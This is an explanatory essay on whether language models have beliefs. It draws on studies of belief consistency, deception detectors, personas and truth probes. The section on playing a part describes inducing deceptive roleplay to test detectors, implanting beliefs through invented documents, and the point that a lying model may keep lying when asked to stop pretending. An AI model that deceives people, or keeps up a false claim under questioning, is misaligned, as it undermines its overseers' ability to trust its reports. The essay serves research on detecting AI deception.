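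These failures led other researchers to look for states that behave properly under "and", "or" and "not". But better data won't solve the problem of the imaginary world. A model telling a story might have a state that marks what is true in the story. This state could be coherent, work for every subject the story touches, and guide what the model writes next. Only the accuracy requirement would rule it out, and only where the story departs from the facts.

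### One number behind sixteen answers

A doctor's opinion about whether a patient has kidney disease should affect the probability she states, the tests she orders and the bets she would accept. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers are consistent in the same way, so that a single number z, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, can predict them.

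Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 from each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Three of the questions asked how probable something was, and 13 asked for a decision.

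Some prompts posed the same decision in different words. In one, the rule was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. In another, missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Another offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above one third.

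For each decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve that we can write as

odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^b

where t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and b is how sharply its answer depends on z. Suppose t is 1/3, which is odds of 1/2, and b is 3. If z is 1/2, its odds are 1. Dividing by 1/2 gives 2, and 2 cubed is 8, so the model says yes eight times out of nine. If z is 1/5, the same steps give odds of 1/8, so it says yes once in nine.

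They then estimated z for new cases from the probability answers alone and predicted the decisions, and did the same in reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

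The study covers only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which a program could not read all 16 answers, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. They leave open whether anything in the network corresponds to z, and accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

The results are good evidence that capable models' answers are coherent and that something like a degree of belief guides them. They are weaker evidence that this attitude is belief, because every prompt presents the patient or the game as given. A crime writer working out whom her detective should suspect could also give consistent probabilities and accept sensible bets, but she doesn't believe that there has been a murder.

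### Playing a part

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how the crime writer's case arises in practice. Researchers testing a deception detector need examples of a model trying to make someone believe something the model believes is false, and they often get them by giving the model a role to play. In one example, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and calm expression, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed there was a President to deceive.

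When Smith and colleagues followed such prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always answered as Gemini again. But when they had told Gemini at the start that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say anything else. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. They think telling the model it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself, whereas the White House prompt only gave it a part to play.

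This suggests a test: tell the model to stop pretending and see which claims it still makes. The test is least reliable when the model is lying, which is when we most need it, because the model might keep lying when asked. Researchers can try to avoid this problem by training a known belief into a model, using invented documents that treat the belief as fact. But they then have to check whether the model really believes it, and this training works less well for implausible claims.

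Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to how we normally work out what someone believes. If we know what an animal wants, we can infer what it believes from what it does. We are much less sure what, if anything, a language model wants. In a conversation it also only produces words, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. They suggest that models that write software or use tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their words.

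All of this is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's results, since a model's answers may fit together well within one context and still change when the context does. Chalmers suggests that when a model's verdict depends on the prompt, the model makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares the model to people who are in between believing something and not believing it.

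### Whose belief?

If Gemini believes that it is Qwen in one conversation and that it is Gemini in another, then either one believer contradicts itself or there are two believers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider several candidates for the believer. One is the network itself, which would hold both beliefs at once. Another is the *virtual instance*, the network as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever computers it runs on.

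Beckmann and Butlin argue for the virtual instance on the grounds that internal states carry over from word to word within a conversation. In one experiment, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model takes over halfway through a conversation, it has to build its own internal states from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the two models would be two minds, whereas Chalmers prefers to count the whole conversation as one thing we are talking to.

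They also propose two views based on *personas*, stable characters that a network can take on repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant its developers train it to be. A mind might last only as long as a persona stays active in a conversation, or it might consist of whatever in the network produces that persona in every conversation where it appears. In a small experiment, they led the model Qwen 3 32B into a persona that claimed to be conscious, then altered the stored activations from its earlier replies. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one always called itself a language model. They call this result preliminary and do not choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views.

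Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found in 2026 that a direction in a model's activations that encodes whether a claim is true depends on the persona. If so, a truth probe detects what the current persona takes to be true, and another persona in the same network may take different claims to be true. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models played historical figures convincingly, their representations of truth stayed largely intact. If a model playing a medieval astronomer writes that the Sun goes round the Earth while its internal states still mark the claim as false, that is good evidence that the model doesn't believe what it writes.

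Smolin and Wilder measured how much belief varies between conversations. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than decisions made after the same one.

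Whether a belief belongs to the network or to a single conversation may depend on the belief. A model's information that Paris is in France comes from its weights and affects nearly every conversation, so it is natural to attribute that belief to the network. If a dispatcher mentions in one conversation that a bridge is closed, the information is present only there, so the belief, if there is one, belongs to that conversation.

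### Attitudes without a mind

Chalmers's notion of *generalized propositional attitudes* lets us describe what a system represents without deciding whether it is a believer. These are states that represent something as being so, or as something to bring about, and help to explain what the system does, but do not require a mind. Chalmers gives a thermostat as an example of a system that has them. We could then say that the route planner "models" the bridge as closed.

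A sceptic can reply that this changes the subject. We asked whether the model believes that the bridge is closed, but showed only that it has a different attitude, which we defined so that a thermostat can have it too. Chalmers accepts that whether AI systems have genuine beliefs is a separate question worth investigating. He adds that several notions are close to belief, so arguments about which one is *really* belief are partly about words. This answer is good enough for the delivery company, which needs to know whether the planner will send its vans to the bridge, but not for blaming the planner for lying, because a liar has to believe that what she says is false.

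Gottlieb and colleagues raise a different doubt. They argue that if language models think at all, they only associate one thought with another and never infer. The smell of chlorine can make someone think of a swimming pool without giving her a reason to believe there is one. Similarly, the planner's state might cause it to choose the ferry without being its reason for doing so. If the planner switches back to the bridge when told that the bridge has reopened, it seems to be responding to a reason. But Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that the new words merely set off different associations.

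### What the route planner believes

Suppose we want to know whether the planner, in this morning's conversation, believes that the bridge is closed. Some evidence supports only the claim that one of its states represents this:

| What we find | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe reads *the bridge is closed* from the activations, and editing them changes the planner's answers | A state represents that the bridge is closed |
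| The same state occurs after "Suppose the bridge is closed" | The state does not by itself show belief |
| The planner writes "The bridge is closed" as a line for a ferryman in a story | The sentence has that content, and a state may represent it |
| Asked only for the fastest route, the planner sends the vans by ferry | Belief, if it would otherwise have chosen the bridge |
| It gives a high probability that the bridge is closed, in several wordings, and turns down a bet that it is open | Belief |
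| It keeps to this when we tell it to stop any pretence, and gives it up when the highway authority reopens the bridge | Belief |

Each of the last three findings has another possible explanation. For example, the planner may choose the ferry because it has picked up a preference for ferries. We can check this by asking it for something different, such as the cheapest route, or a route for a driver who wants to photograph the bridge without traffic. If the planner believes the bridge is closed, its choice should change with each request, in ways that fit that belief.

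Even then, we may not know exactly what it believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says he left his keycard at home but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, the planner might believe that the bridge is closed, or only that the authority's website lists it as closed, and it would usually choose the same route either way. We could separate the two by telling it that the website is a week out of date. If it still reports that the website lists the bridge as closed but is no longer sure the bridge is closed, it can distinguish the two claims.
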